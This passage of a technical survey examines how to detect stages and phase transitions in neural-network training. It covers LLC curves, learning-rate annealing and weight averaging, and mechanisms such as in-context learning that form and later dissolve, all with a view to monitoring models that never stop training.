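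The pictures also revealed a cluster of spaces and line breaks that follow a run of other spacing tokens. The cluster was roughly ordered by the length of the run, and the researchers think the model learned to count spacing tokens. It was separate from the main body at step 9,000 and had joined it at one end by step 17,500. The other end joined at some point before step 49,900, during LM5, where Hoogland and colleagues had found nothing. This is weak evidence of a new stage, because UMAP can distort distances, two of the four seeds never showed the separation, and the 2025 study still lists the main developments of LM5 as undetermined. But it does show that whether researchers find a change depends on what they look for.

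Averages like these would suit a live model better than the stage boundaries do. The token categories, such as numbers, word endings and repeated patterns, come from the text alone, so an observer can calculate the averages from the current checkpoint alone. The main limitation is scale. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied susceptibilities to a Pythia model with 14 million weights and found groups of tokens that corresponded to hundreds of patterns, but deployed models are far larger.

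### What researchers mean by a phase transition

"Phase transition" has at least four meanings in work on neural networks, and an event that fits one may not fit another.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of transition in a network small enough that many of its critical points can be worked out mathematically. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior jumps from one region of weight space to another. A dynamical transition happens when a single training run moves from near one critical point of the loss to near another without passing a third.

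The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and tries to reconstruct them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and at many critical points the arrows form regular polygons. With a pentagon, the network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048, and a higher LLC, 8.5. The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 samples, and sampling from the posterior showed the switch between 600 and 700.

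They then trained networks on 1,000 samples, more than enough for the hexagon to have the most posterior mass. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the loss values of known polygons, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss fell. Some runs moved from a square to a pentagon, but they never saw one move from a pentagon to a hexagon. They concluded that there is "no *necessary* relation" between Bayesian transitions and transitions in training. A Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. They suggested a connection in the other direction, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

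The missing transition matters when training has no end. Chen and colleagues say the move to a hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. If the chance were one in a million per step, a run of 50,000 steps would have about a 5% chance of making the move, and a run of 5 million steps about a 99% chance. We can't tell from a finished run whether a transition is impossible or needs longer. But neither definition is easy to apply to a live model. The Bayesian one counts samples from a single distribution, and the dynamical one requires a list of critical points, which nobody has for a large language model.

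In a third sense, a stage is a sudden improvement in a score. The simplest score is the overall loss, but Barez and colleagues point out that it hides most transitions. A model may learn many abilities abruptly but at different times, because some are useful more often than others, and the jumps can add up to a smooth curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that no transitions occurred. Researchers find more transitions when they score one ability at every checkpoint. This works on a live model as long as the test stays the same, but it covers only the abilities someone thought to test.

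The fourth meaning is a rapid change in one of many possible internal quantities. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) lists studies that track how quickly the network's response to training changes, how the curvature of the loss changes, and how two copies of a network develop when trained from the same early checkpoint on different random batches. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) ranks a set of values calculated during training, finds the largest gap between neighbours and counts a transition whenever that gap moves. In a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the gap moved from third place to second at step 17,800, when the training text changed to a different collection. By this definition, changing the data is enough to cause a phase transition. Such a transition may be useful as an alarm, but it doesn't show whether the model would have changed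 without the new data.

### Whether the jumps are real

One objection is that a jump may come from how researchers score the task. Suppose a task counts as solved only if a model gets ten tokens in a row right. If the model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its chance of solving the task rises from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of scoring like this, and that they improve gradually under a continuous measure.

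*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tested the objection on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Attention heads suddenly began to link grammatically related words, and soon afterwards the model's results on grammar tests jumped. Both scores use a form of accuracy, but the jumps remained when the researchers replaced them with continuous versions. For the attention heads, they measured how much attention the correct word received instead of whether it received the most. The LLC does not depend on a threshold either, so the objection does not apply to the curve itself. However, researchers reintroduce a threshold when they draw the stage boundaries, because they must choose how flat a plateau has to be.

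Another objection is that ordinary progress will look like a jump if the optimizer, which updates the weights, suddenly takes longer steps. In the BERT study the learning rate was already falling smoothly when the jumps occurred. The jumps also appeared when the researchers replaced the step count with the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point or the total distance they had travelled. Hoogland and colleagues' language model had a constant learning rate, so a change of schedule could not have produced its boundaries. In their regression model the learning rate peaked at step 250,000, in the middle of LR4 and far from any boundary.

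These replies show that longer steps alone do not explain the jumps, but they do not show that the jumps are inevitable. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* notes that the jumps might disappear with a different architecture or better settings. Engineers may change the settings of a live model many times, so anyone looking for transitions in it also needs a record of those changes.

### Applying the method without an end point

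A recent boundary is provisional because the smoothing uses later checkpoints as well as earlier ones. Suppose the first four LLC estimates are 50, 54, 57 and 56 (invented numbers), and each is smoothed by averaging it with its immediate neighbours. If the fifth estimate is 50, the smoothed curve peaks at the third checkpoint, which becomes a boundary. If the fifth is 60, the curve keeps rising and there is no boundary. A Gaussian process uses more neighbours than this simple average, so its recent boundaries may take longer to settle.

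The logarithmic clock causes a different problem, because it compresses changes late in training. Hoogland and colleagues use it because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. On this scale, LM4, in which the step count doubled from 8,500 to 17,000, is as long as a stage that runs from step one million to step two million. A change that began at step one million and took 8,500 steps would be about 80 times shorter than LM4 on the same scale, and smoothing suited to earlier stages could easily erase it.

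The clock also affects which plateaus count. The slope against the logarithm of time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number:

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t} = t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt}$$

If the curve is exactly flat, its slope is zero whether measured against steps or the logarithm of steps. If the LLC is rising by 1 every 10,000 steps, the logarithmic slope is 1 at step 10,000 and 100 at step one million. With a tolerance of 5, the same rise could count as a plateau early in training but not late. Multiplying by the step number also magnifies noise in the late estimates.

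When the training data change partway through a run, it is unclear whether to keep counting steps from the start of the run or to restart the count. Suppose the data change at step one million and, 10,000 steps later, the LLC is rising by 1 every 10,000 steps. Its slope against log steps is 101 if the count started with the run and 1 if it restarted with the new data, so only the second is within a tolerance of 5. Restarting sounds reasonable after one large change, since the model may again be learning quickly. It makes little sense for Cursor's Composer, whose training data change with every five-hour cycle, because the count would always be near zero. If new data are mixed in gradually, there is no obvious point at which to restart.

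*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for sudden changes against the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, rather than its logarithm. The study tracked how often correct and incorrect words appeared in a small model's output, and compared the variation with what would be expected if the words occurred at random at a constant rate. Several of its statistics changed abruptly at the same point. For a live model, the total number of training tokens is a safer measure of training time than epochs, because new data keep arriving and a complete pass may never happen.

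### A definition that uses only the past

A workable definition of a stage for a live model has to name one measurement, a fixed set of probe data, a clock that does not depend on the length of the run, and a rule that uses only checkpoints already saved. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) comes close. The study trained image classifiers and measured how well each layer separated the classes. It recorded a transition at epoch $t$ if, in any layer, the separation $S$ satisfied

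$$\frac{|S(t) - S(t-1)|}{S(0)} > 0.05$$

This rule does not depend on later checkpoints, but it does depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. A change of 10% between two epochs counts as a transition, but the same change spread evenly over four checkpoints does not. A layer that drifted by 4% of its starting value every epoch for ten epochs would end up 40% away without triggering the rule. Comparing each checkpoint with the one at the last boundary, instead of the previous one, would catch this drift.

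The 5% threshold is another weak point, and the study did not test a full range of alternatives. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that results can depend heavily on such a choice. It identified phases by how close an agent's behaviour came to already known example behaviours. Varying its threshold changed the measured time between two of the phases by up to 43%, and between another two by at most 25%. Someone monitoring a live model should therefore choose the threshold before looking at the results, and report how the boundaries move under other thresholds.

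A score can also cross a threshold more than once. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) studied grokking, in which a network performs well on its training examples long before it suddenly succeeds on new ones. The paper dated the transition to when accuracy on new examples first reached 95%. Accuracy sometimes dropped below 95% again much later, and a rule based only on current accuracy would have placed those late checkpoints before the transition. The first crossing gives a date that never changes, but a model that later loses the ability still counts as having it, so a live model needs a second rule for losses.

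Under such a definition, one might estimate the LLC of this section's language model after every 10 million training tokens, using the same 100,000 lines of text and the same sampler settings each time. One could declare a boundary when three estimates in a row differ by more than 10% from the estimate at the last boundary. These numbers are only an illustration. Requiring three estimates reduces false alarms from noise but delays detection.

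Unlike the original method, a rule of this kind can miss a pause in the LLC curve, or a small fall followed by a recovery, that smoothing over the whole run would reveal. It also gives only the date and size of a change, so someone still has to investigate what happened, without a finished mechanism like the induction heads of LM4 to trace backwards. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing random seeds to see whether a transition is consistent, and the agreement across five seeds is among the best evidence for LM1 to LM4. This comparison is harder for a company that trains on its users' reactions, which has only one training history because a model started from a different seed would have given those users different answers.

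## Learning-rate experiments: reading checkpoints that were never annealed

A high learning rate keeps a model's weights moving at random, so two checkpoints from the same run can differ even when nothing of interest happened between them. Experiments with learning-rate schedules show how large this random variation can be. They also suggest that annealing, which removes most of it, changes how the model responds to further training.

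### Why the weights keep bouncing

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, explain the effect with a single weight $x$ whose loss is $\frac{1}{2}dx^2$. The best value of the weight is 0, and $d$ is the curvature of the loss. Each batch of data gives a slope of $dx$ plus a random error $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ is

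$$x \leftarrow (1 - \eta d)\,x - \eta\,\xi$$

The first term pulls the weight towards 0 and the second pushes it in a random direction. Even a weight that sits exactly at 0 moves away at the next step. After many steps the pull and the noise balance, and the variance $v$ of the weight stops changing. One step turns a variance of $v$ into $(1-\eta d)^2 v + \eta^2\sigma^2$, and setting this equal to $v$ gives

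$$v = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{d\,(2 - \eta d)}$$

for any $\eta d$ between 0 and 2. With $d = \sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.053 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.01. Longer training does not reduce it. Hu and colleagues also give a standard bound for more general losses, in which one part of the error shrinks as training continues and another part, proportional to the learning rate, remains.

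Two checkpoints of this weight, saved at a learning rate of 0.1 and far enough apart to be independent, will typically differ by about 0.32, the square root of twice the variance. If new data had moved the best value of the weight by 0.1, a researcher could not detect the shift from one pair of checkpoints. Averaging about 42 independent checkpoints from before the shift and 42 from after would reduce the typical random difference to 0.05, half the size of the shift.

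The number of steps that must separate two checkpoints for their noise to be nearly independent depends on the curvature. With $d = 1$, the correlation between them falls to 0.1 after 22 steps. With $d = 0.001$ it takes about 23,000 steps, so checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would share most of their noise in that direction and look more stable than they are. These figures are only illustrative, because curvature and noise vary greatly between directions in a real network. Some measurements may also be insensitive to the directions in which the weights fluctuate most.

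The most recent batches have a particularly strong effect on an unannealed checkpoint. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, trained a language model with 210 million weights and measured its perplexity, a score for prediction error, on its own training batches in their original order. The checkpoint saved before annealing did markedly better on the batches it had seen last. After annealing, perplexity was U-shaped across the batches, rising towards the end because the model had seen the final batches at a learning rate close to zero and learned almost nothing from them. A model still in training could therefore score well on probe data that resemble its last few hours of training, but the score would soon worsen.

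### A schedule with no fixed length

The common cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a curve whose length engineers must choose in advance. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule instead keeps the learning rate constant after a short warmup, for as long as the engineers like. When they want a finished model, they anneal a copy of a checkpoint, and the main run can continue from the original at the constant rate.

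This saves computing time when engineers want several finished models. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of models finished at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps. If decay takes up a tenth of each model's training, WSD needs 53,750 steps in total, compared with 87,500 for three separate cosine runs.

An open-ended schedule also suits developers whose data are still improving. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe two Japanese language models, each trained on about 12 trillion tokens, and say that the best mixture of training text changes as new datasets appear. They trained on one corpus for 6.3 trillion tokens, then switched to an updated one with more mathematics and code for another 4.2 trillion. They then trained for 0.8 trillion tokens to improve question answering and 0.4 trillion to handle longer documents.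 Anyone annealing a branch from such a run has to choose which corpus to use, and that choice affects what the branch learns.

Under WSD, the loss stays high throughout the constant phase, then drops sharply during decay, often to a better value than a cosine schedule reaches. Wen and colleagues explain this by picturing the loss as a steep valley with a river along its floor. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides but move quickly downstream. Lowering the rate brings them down to the river, and the loss then reflects their progress downstream.

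In the theorem, the expected loss is the height of the river at that point plus a hillside term proportional to the learning rate. The proof assumes that the river is straight and that noise acts only across it. If real training behaves similarly, two checkpoints from the same constant-rate run have about the same hillside loss on average, so the difference between their losses mostly reflects progress along the river.

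Wen and colleagues tested the picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant rate and measured the loss at points on a straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite hillsides. They then annealed a branch from the 20-billion-token checkpoint for 5 billion tokens, and the loss fell smoothly along the straight line from the branch's start to its end. Dremov and colleagues later plotted the loss around their model during annealing and saw a valley at the start, a fainter one halfway through, and only a basin at the end.

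Annealing helps some predictions more than others. Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep hillsides of the loss landscape come from predictions with many plausible answers, such as the word after "I am", and that nearly certain facts lie along the river. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented sentences, each naming a resident of a city. In some cities almost everyone had the same name, and in others the names varied widely. The more varied a city's names, the more a decaying learning rate helped compared with a constant one (a rank correlation of 0.39). For the predictable cities, the loss was slightly worse with decay. Annealing may therefore appear to help less on probe data made up mostly of facts than on open-ended text.

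### Three ways to take a reading

An observer can measure a live model's checkpoint as it is, average the weights from many recent steps and measure the average, or anneal a branch and measure that. The usual form of averaging is an exponential moving average (EMA). After each step, the new average is $\beta$ times the old average plus $1 - \beta$ times the current weights, so with $\beta = 0.99$ it mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. Formulas from Hu and colleagues give these results for the single weight with $d = \sigma^2 = 1$:

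| What the observer measures | Typical random difference between two readings | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| The weight as it is, at learning rate 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.026 |
| A moving average with $\beta = 0.99$ | 0.10 | 0.0023 |
| A moving average with $\beta = 0.999$ | 0.03 | 0.00025 |
| A branch that has settled at learning rate 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |

Measuring the checkpoint as it is gives the noisiest reading, but it describes the model that is being trained. If the developers deploy checkpoints straight from the main run, users interact with the bouncing weights and their excess loss of 0.026. An observer can reduce the noise by averaging measurements from many neighbouring checkpoints, and the average loss will still be 0.026. Averaging the weights instead gives a loss of 0.0023, but for a model that may never have been in use. Averaged weights are the right thing to measure when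 developers deploy them, as they commonly do with image generators.

Averaging weights needs only a second copy of the weights and no extra training steps. The average lags behind the model, by about 1,000 steps at $\beta = 0.999$, and for a while after a change of data it mixes weights from before and after. It can also settle away from the minimum. Hu and colleagues give the example of a loss that rises more steeply on the left of its minimum than on the right. Noise pushes the weight both ways, but the steeper slope returns it faster from the left, so it spends more time on the right. The average ends up to the right of the minimum, however many steps it covers.

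Annealing lowers the noise in the training itself, and its results differ from those of weight averaging. Hu and colleagues trained an image generator with 675 million weights at a constant learning rate and annealed five branches from it, each for 40,000 steps. They measured FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). At step 400,000, the constant-rate model with averaged weights scored 9.21. The branch annealed from step 360,000 scored 9.49 without averaging and 9.12 with it. Annealing combined with averaging beat the constant-rate average at four of the five starting points and was slightly worse at the other. Whether a branch looks better than the main run can therefore depend on when it starts. Language models may respond differently.

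Wen and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in language models. At a high learning rate the loss occasionally spikes, and starting the decay soon after a spike typically raised the final validation loss by 0.01 or more. They recommend waiting for the loss to recover or starting the decay from an earlier checkpoint. Someone who anneals branches at fixed intervals would sometimes start soon after a spike and might mistake the poor result for a lasting change in the model.

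A single branch is also one random outcome among many. Dremov and colleagues annealed the same checkpoint nine times with the same data in different orders. Schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer produced models that improved more but also varied more. They also annealed four branches on separate portions of data and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model beat the individual branches but not one longer run on all the same data. Averaging branches gives a steadier reading of a checkpoint, but it doesn't show how further training would have changed the model.

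The main obstacle to annealing a model that never stops training is the compute required. If decay must make up a tenth of all training up to the end of each branch, branches get longer as training continues. With evenly spaced branches, annealing has used as much compute as the main run by the end of the seventeenth branch. Shorter branches may be enough for some purposes, though Wen and colleagues' results held steady only for decays of about 8% to 12% of training.

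Observers can avoid side branches if the developers anneal the main run itself. Wen and colleagues proposed a variant of WSD in which training resumes at the high rate from the annealed model instead of going back to the checkpoint before it. Each annealed model would then be a checkpoint of the live model. In tests on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, the annealed checkpoints at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens had validation losses within 0.006 of those of separately planned cosine runs. However, these experiments did not involve a strong shift in the data.

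### Whether annealing changes the order

An observer may only need to know which of two checkpoints or training recipes is ahead. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models with different lengths of warmup followed by a constant learning rate, and compared their validation losses. They report that adding a decay phase largely preserves how the warmup lengths rank by loss. This is encouraging for anyone who reads unannealed checkpoints. It also fits the river-valley picture, in which runs with the same learning rate should bounce by similar amounts, so annealing should lower their losses by similar amounts.

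We can't rely on the same reasoning when runs have different learning rates. Wen and colleagues compared schedules and found that a WSD run has a higher loss than a cosine run at the same step before decay, but often a lower one after decay. In those cases, comparing the unannealed checkpoint would rank the two runs in the wrong order. If the operators of a live model change its learning rate, they should expect the loss to jump for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

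Topollai and Choromanska also found that the order can change with time. In one pair of runs at a high learning rate, the model with the longer warmup was behind when both warmups had ended but ahead later. The best runs they tested spent between 23% and 39% of their 128,000 steps on warmup, which would look wasteful in an early comparison. For a live model, one recipe can be called better than another only for a stated amount of training, whether or not the observer anneals. Their result also covers only loss, and two checkpoints could keep their order by loss while their order by LLC reversed.

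### An annealed branch responds differently to new training

The variance formula has $2 - \eta d$ in its denominator, so the bouncing grows without bound as the curvature $d$ approaches $2/\eta$. A model cannot stay where the largest curvature, called the sharpness, exceeds this limit. The limit is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at 0.01, so lowering the rate lets the weights enter regions that were previously too sharply curved.

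In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for this effect in the checkpoints of five language models. Calculating the true sharpness of a large model takes too much compute, so they added a very small amount of random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained with WSD. In both, sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose rapidly once the learning rate began to fall.

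They then fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in training for 500 steps on instruction-following data, and measured how much accuracy each lost on six general tests. For SmolLM3, the accuracy loss rose suddenly at the point where the learning rate had begun to fall. They also measured feature drift, as the angle between the main directions of activation before and after fine-tuning. This angle was steady for checkpoints from the constant learning-rate phase and surged for those from the decay phase. In Gemma 3 1B, the angle tracked changes in sparse-autoencoder features almost perfectly, which suggests that it captures the kind of change that feature-based methods would detect.

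This evidence is correlational, and Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim that decay caused the rise. Their one direct test did not reproduce the rise. They continued SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed similar curves in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that 2,000 steps were too few, or that switching to a different training corpus disturbed the result. The test had already taken more than 50 hours on four GPUs.

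Controlled experiments on smaller models give firmer support for the effect on forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and varied only the length of the decay. Decaying for 20% of training gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but decaying for 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance between learning to write code and keeping old abilities. They did not test a model with no decay, so the result shows that longer annealing does more harm but not how an unannealed checkpoint would compare.

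The method of annealing matters as well as its length, because two annealed branches can score about the same and still respond differently to further training. Watts and colleagues trained a finished one-billion-weight model for another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. One version used the standard optimizer and the other used sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. The two versions scored 43.2 and 42.9 on general tests. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the sharpness-aware version lost 31% less of its score than the standard one, but it had no advantage on a music dataset.

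If a model will go on training, one of the main things an observer wants to know is how it reacts to the next update. The developers of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, might want to know how easily users' feedback could erase its refusals. If they anneal a branch and test the refusals there, they may find them more fragile than in the live model. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments measured general abilities, not refusals. Sharpness could also inflate the branch's LLC estimate, since estimates made under strong localization rise with steepness.

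### The comparison that interpretability still needs

Dremov and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer every 1,000 steps as their model annealed. Each probe predicts the next token directly from that layer's activations. The probes improved throughout the decay, most of all in the last layers. A better probe score could mean that the same features became cleaner or that different ones formed. Dremov and colleagues say they reached no useful conclusions from the probes and that the mechanistic changes remain unclear, and they suggest model diffing as a next step.

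The stages that Hoogland and colleagues identified do not settle the question either, because they never trained the same model both with and without annealing. Rofin and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each checkpoint's features, which does not show whether the features were the same before and after learning-rate decay.

A direct test would take the small language model from Hoogland and colleagues' study, train it at a constant rate, and anneal a branch from each of ten evenly spaced checkpoints. Each branch should train on the same batches that the main run uses next. The main run's checkpoint at the same step then differs from the branch only in learning rate, so comparing the two separates the effect of annealing from that of more training. Together, the ten branches would need about 60% as many steps as the main run.

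Researchers could then estimate the LLC, score the induction heads and extract features at the end of each branch and in its control. If induction heads form between the same two checkpoints in both sets of readings, unannealed checkpoints are good enough to date that event. Bouncing alone will make some features hard to match, so features need a further comparison. A second constant-rate continuation, with the batches in a different order, would show how many features fail to match because of bouncing. Only mismatches beyond that number would count as an effect of annealing.

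## Fixed-data experiments: mechanisms that form and later dissolve

Checkpoints can also differ because a network has learned a mechanism, relied on it for a long time and then lost it, even though the data distribution stayed the same. Dissolution, the weakening or loss of a learned mechanism during further training, is easy to overlook because the training loss often keeps falling while it happens.

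### An ability that came and went

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight labelled pictures, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could find a match in the context and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead use labels stored in its weights. Both strategies solved every training sequence, so you can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used.

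Two tests separate them. To test answering from context, the researchers showed four pictures of each of two characters and gave the characters the labels 0 and 1 at random in every sequence, so stored labels don't help and guessing is right half the time. To test memory, they kept the usual labels but left the ninth picture's character out of the context, so the model couldn't copy the answer from it.

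In the main experiment, a 12-layer model learned 1,600 characters. Its accuracy at answering from context rose, peaked and then declined, while its accuracy from memory rose slowly. Training accuracy was 100%, and the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had found in 2022 that the same settings strongly encouraged in-context learning, but they stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak. The new runs continued for up to 50 million steps.

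A change in the data cannot explain the decline, because the same procedure generated every sequence. Repetition of whole sequences cannot explain it either, because the model saw at most 1.6 billion of the more than $10^{27}$ possible sequences. It did, however, see each of the 32,000 pictures many thousands of times.

The ability faded at every model depth the researchers tried, and on eight datasets built from the LLaMA language models' token representations instead of pictures. Training on more characters raised the peak and slowed the decline. The decline also came later when a few characters were common and most were rare, as words are in ordinary text. The researchers suggest that this may be why nobody had reported the effect in large language models, which they did not test. The most reliable remedy was a penalty on large weights. A moderate penalty prevented the decline for as long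 as the runs lasted, but the ability still declined when the penalty was too strong.

### What replaced it

The 2023 study concluded that answering from memory had replaced answering from context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a two-layer transformer small enough to analyse in detail, and found instead a hybrid of the two strategies. Their model remembered which label belonged to a character, but it could produce that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the context, no matter which picture it accompanied. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

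Their sequences contain only two labelled pictures before the one to be labelled. Suppose that during training character X always has the label 24 and Y always has 25, and that the model now has to label a picture of X. The strategies give these answers:

| Context | Answering from context | Hybrid | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence: X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| New labels: X 0, Y 1 | 0 | A guess | 24 |
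| Swapped labels: X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Right label, wrong picture: Z 24, Y 25 | A guess | 24 | 24 |
| No help: Z 26, Y 25 | A guess | A guess | 24 |

The model performed barely above chance on sequences like those in the last row, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. The hybrid can't solve the sequences with new labels, so they show whether the model can still answer from context. The sequences with swapped labels show which strategy determines the answer. If the context's answer is counted as correct, accuracy on them is 100% when the model answers from context and 0% when it uses the hybrid. Both strategies were detectable from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, and over that period the model shifted from using one to using the other.

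The swapped test can also detect a decline earlier than the ordinary test. When Singh and colleagues used a similar test in 2023 on models that had learned 12,800 characters, it showed a decline within a run too short for the ordinary test to show one.

In the induction circuit that answers from context, first-layer heads link each label to the picture before it, and second-layer heads use the link to find the right label. To find out which layer had caused the change, Singh and colleagues moved weights between checkpoints of the same run. Putting the final second layer into checkpoints from after the circuit had formed made little difference. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the model behaved as it had at that checkpoint. The first-layer heads had therefore caused the switch, by attending to their own position instead of the previous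 one. The second-layer heads still found a label and copied it, but now as part of the hybrid.

The two strategies also helped each other. When the researchers trained a network only on sequences that it had to answer from context, it stayed on a plateau for a long time. When they gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of the original run and held them fixed, it learned quickly. They borrow the word "coopetition", for rivals that also cooperate, and capture the idea in a small model with the loss

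$$\left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The letters $a$ to $d$ are lists of adjustable numbers, and the starred letters are their target values. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next, so a mechanism works only when all three of its parts are right. Answering from context uses $a$, the hybrid uses $d$, and they share $b$ and $c$. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. A loss proportional to $\mu$ remains if $a$ reaches its target and $d$ is zero, but the loss is zero if $d$ reaches its target and $a$ is zero. Because $d$ is eight times as long as $a$, it takes longer to learn. In simulations, $a$ grew first and then shrank back to zero as $d$ caught up.

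Under the small model, the faster mechanism should survive if $\mu$ is zero, meaning that it fits the data as well as the slower one. In the original sequences, the matching picture was a different drawing of the same character, which made matching harder. When the researchers replaced it with an exact copy of the picture to be labelled, answering from context persisted to the end of training. The same change worked in 12-layer models. This is stronger evidence for the small model than the simulations are, because the experiment tested a prediction that could have failed.

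### Accuracy bought with complexity

The same kind of reversal occurs in regression. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained larger versions of the regression model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages, but this time they drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of $M$ rules. They call $M$ the task diversity. They varied it from 1 to 32,768 and trained one more model with an unlimited supply of rules.

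A model can solve the task with ridge regression, a general method that estimates any rule from the examples. It can also memorise the list and average the known rules, giving each rule $t_m$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

where $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the example inputs and outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, 0.125. If one rule misses the examples by a total squared error of 0.5 and another by 1.5, the first gets about 55 times as much weight. Memorising gives the best possible predictions on the training distribution for any finite $M$, but it fails on rules outside the list.

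With very few rules, the models went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 rules, their loss on new rules first fell towards that of the general method, then rose again as they specialised. For 64 rules, it was lowest at step 9,200 of 150,000. With 362 rules or more, the models learned the general method and kept it. Learning-rate annealing did not cause these changes, because the rate rose for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant.

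To see the detour without assuming either solution, the researchers recorded each checkpoint's 8,192 predictions on the same 512 sequences. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to all checkpoints of all models together. The second direction separated the general method from memorising. However, the first two directions covered only 27.5% of the variation, and this analysis can produce curved paths with turning points even from random drift. The researchers trusted the detour because it coincided with the change in loss on new rules. The directions also depend on every checkpoint in the analysis, so adding new checkpoints from a model still in training could change them.

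Their explanation relies on the free energy formula, which predicts that a simple, less accurate solution should give way to a complex, more accurate one as data accumulate. Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) partly support this. Among models that ended up memorising, the LLC rose with the number of rules and passed the general solution's LLC at about the number where the detour began to appear. But some of the sampling chains behind these estimates had not converged, and the LLC unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules.

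Estimates made during training were harder to interpret. At some task diversities, the LLC jumped around the time the model began to stop using the general method. At others it showed no clear jump, possibly because a separate fall in LLC across all the models hid it. Someone tracking only the LLC would have missed the loss of the general method in those runs.

The theory also predicts that every model with a finite list should eventually switch to memorising, but those with 362 rules or more did not. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too small to memorise well enough, may have needed more training, or may have lost the capacity to change. As with the missing move from pentagon to hexagon, the finished runs can't show whether the switch is impossible or would have happened later.

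### Losing a solution that generalised

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, predicted that grokking, the late move from memorised examples to a general solution, could reverse. In their theory, weight decay shrinks the weights at every step and so favours whichever circuit produces the same output with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every additional training example, while a general one does not, so memorising is more efficient below some critical number of examples.

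Researchers trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113 until the models were right on every test problem, then continued training them on only part of the original data. When that part was smaller than a critical size, test accuracy collapsed from near-perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The critical size was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried, as their theory had predicted. They changed the data only by removing examples, and the model already answered all the remaining ones correctly. A live model could therefore be at risk of the same collapse if its operators narrow the data without adding anything new, though nobody has shown this outside small artificial tasks.

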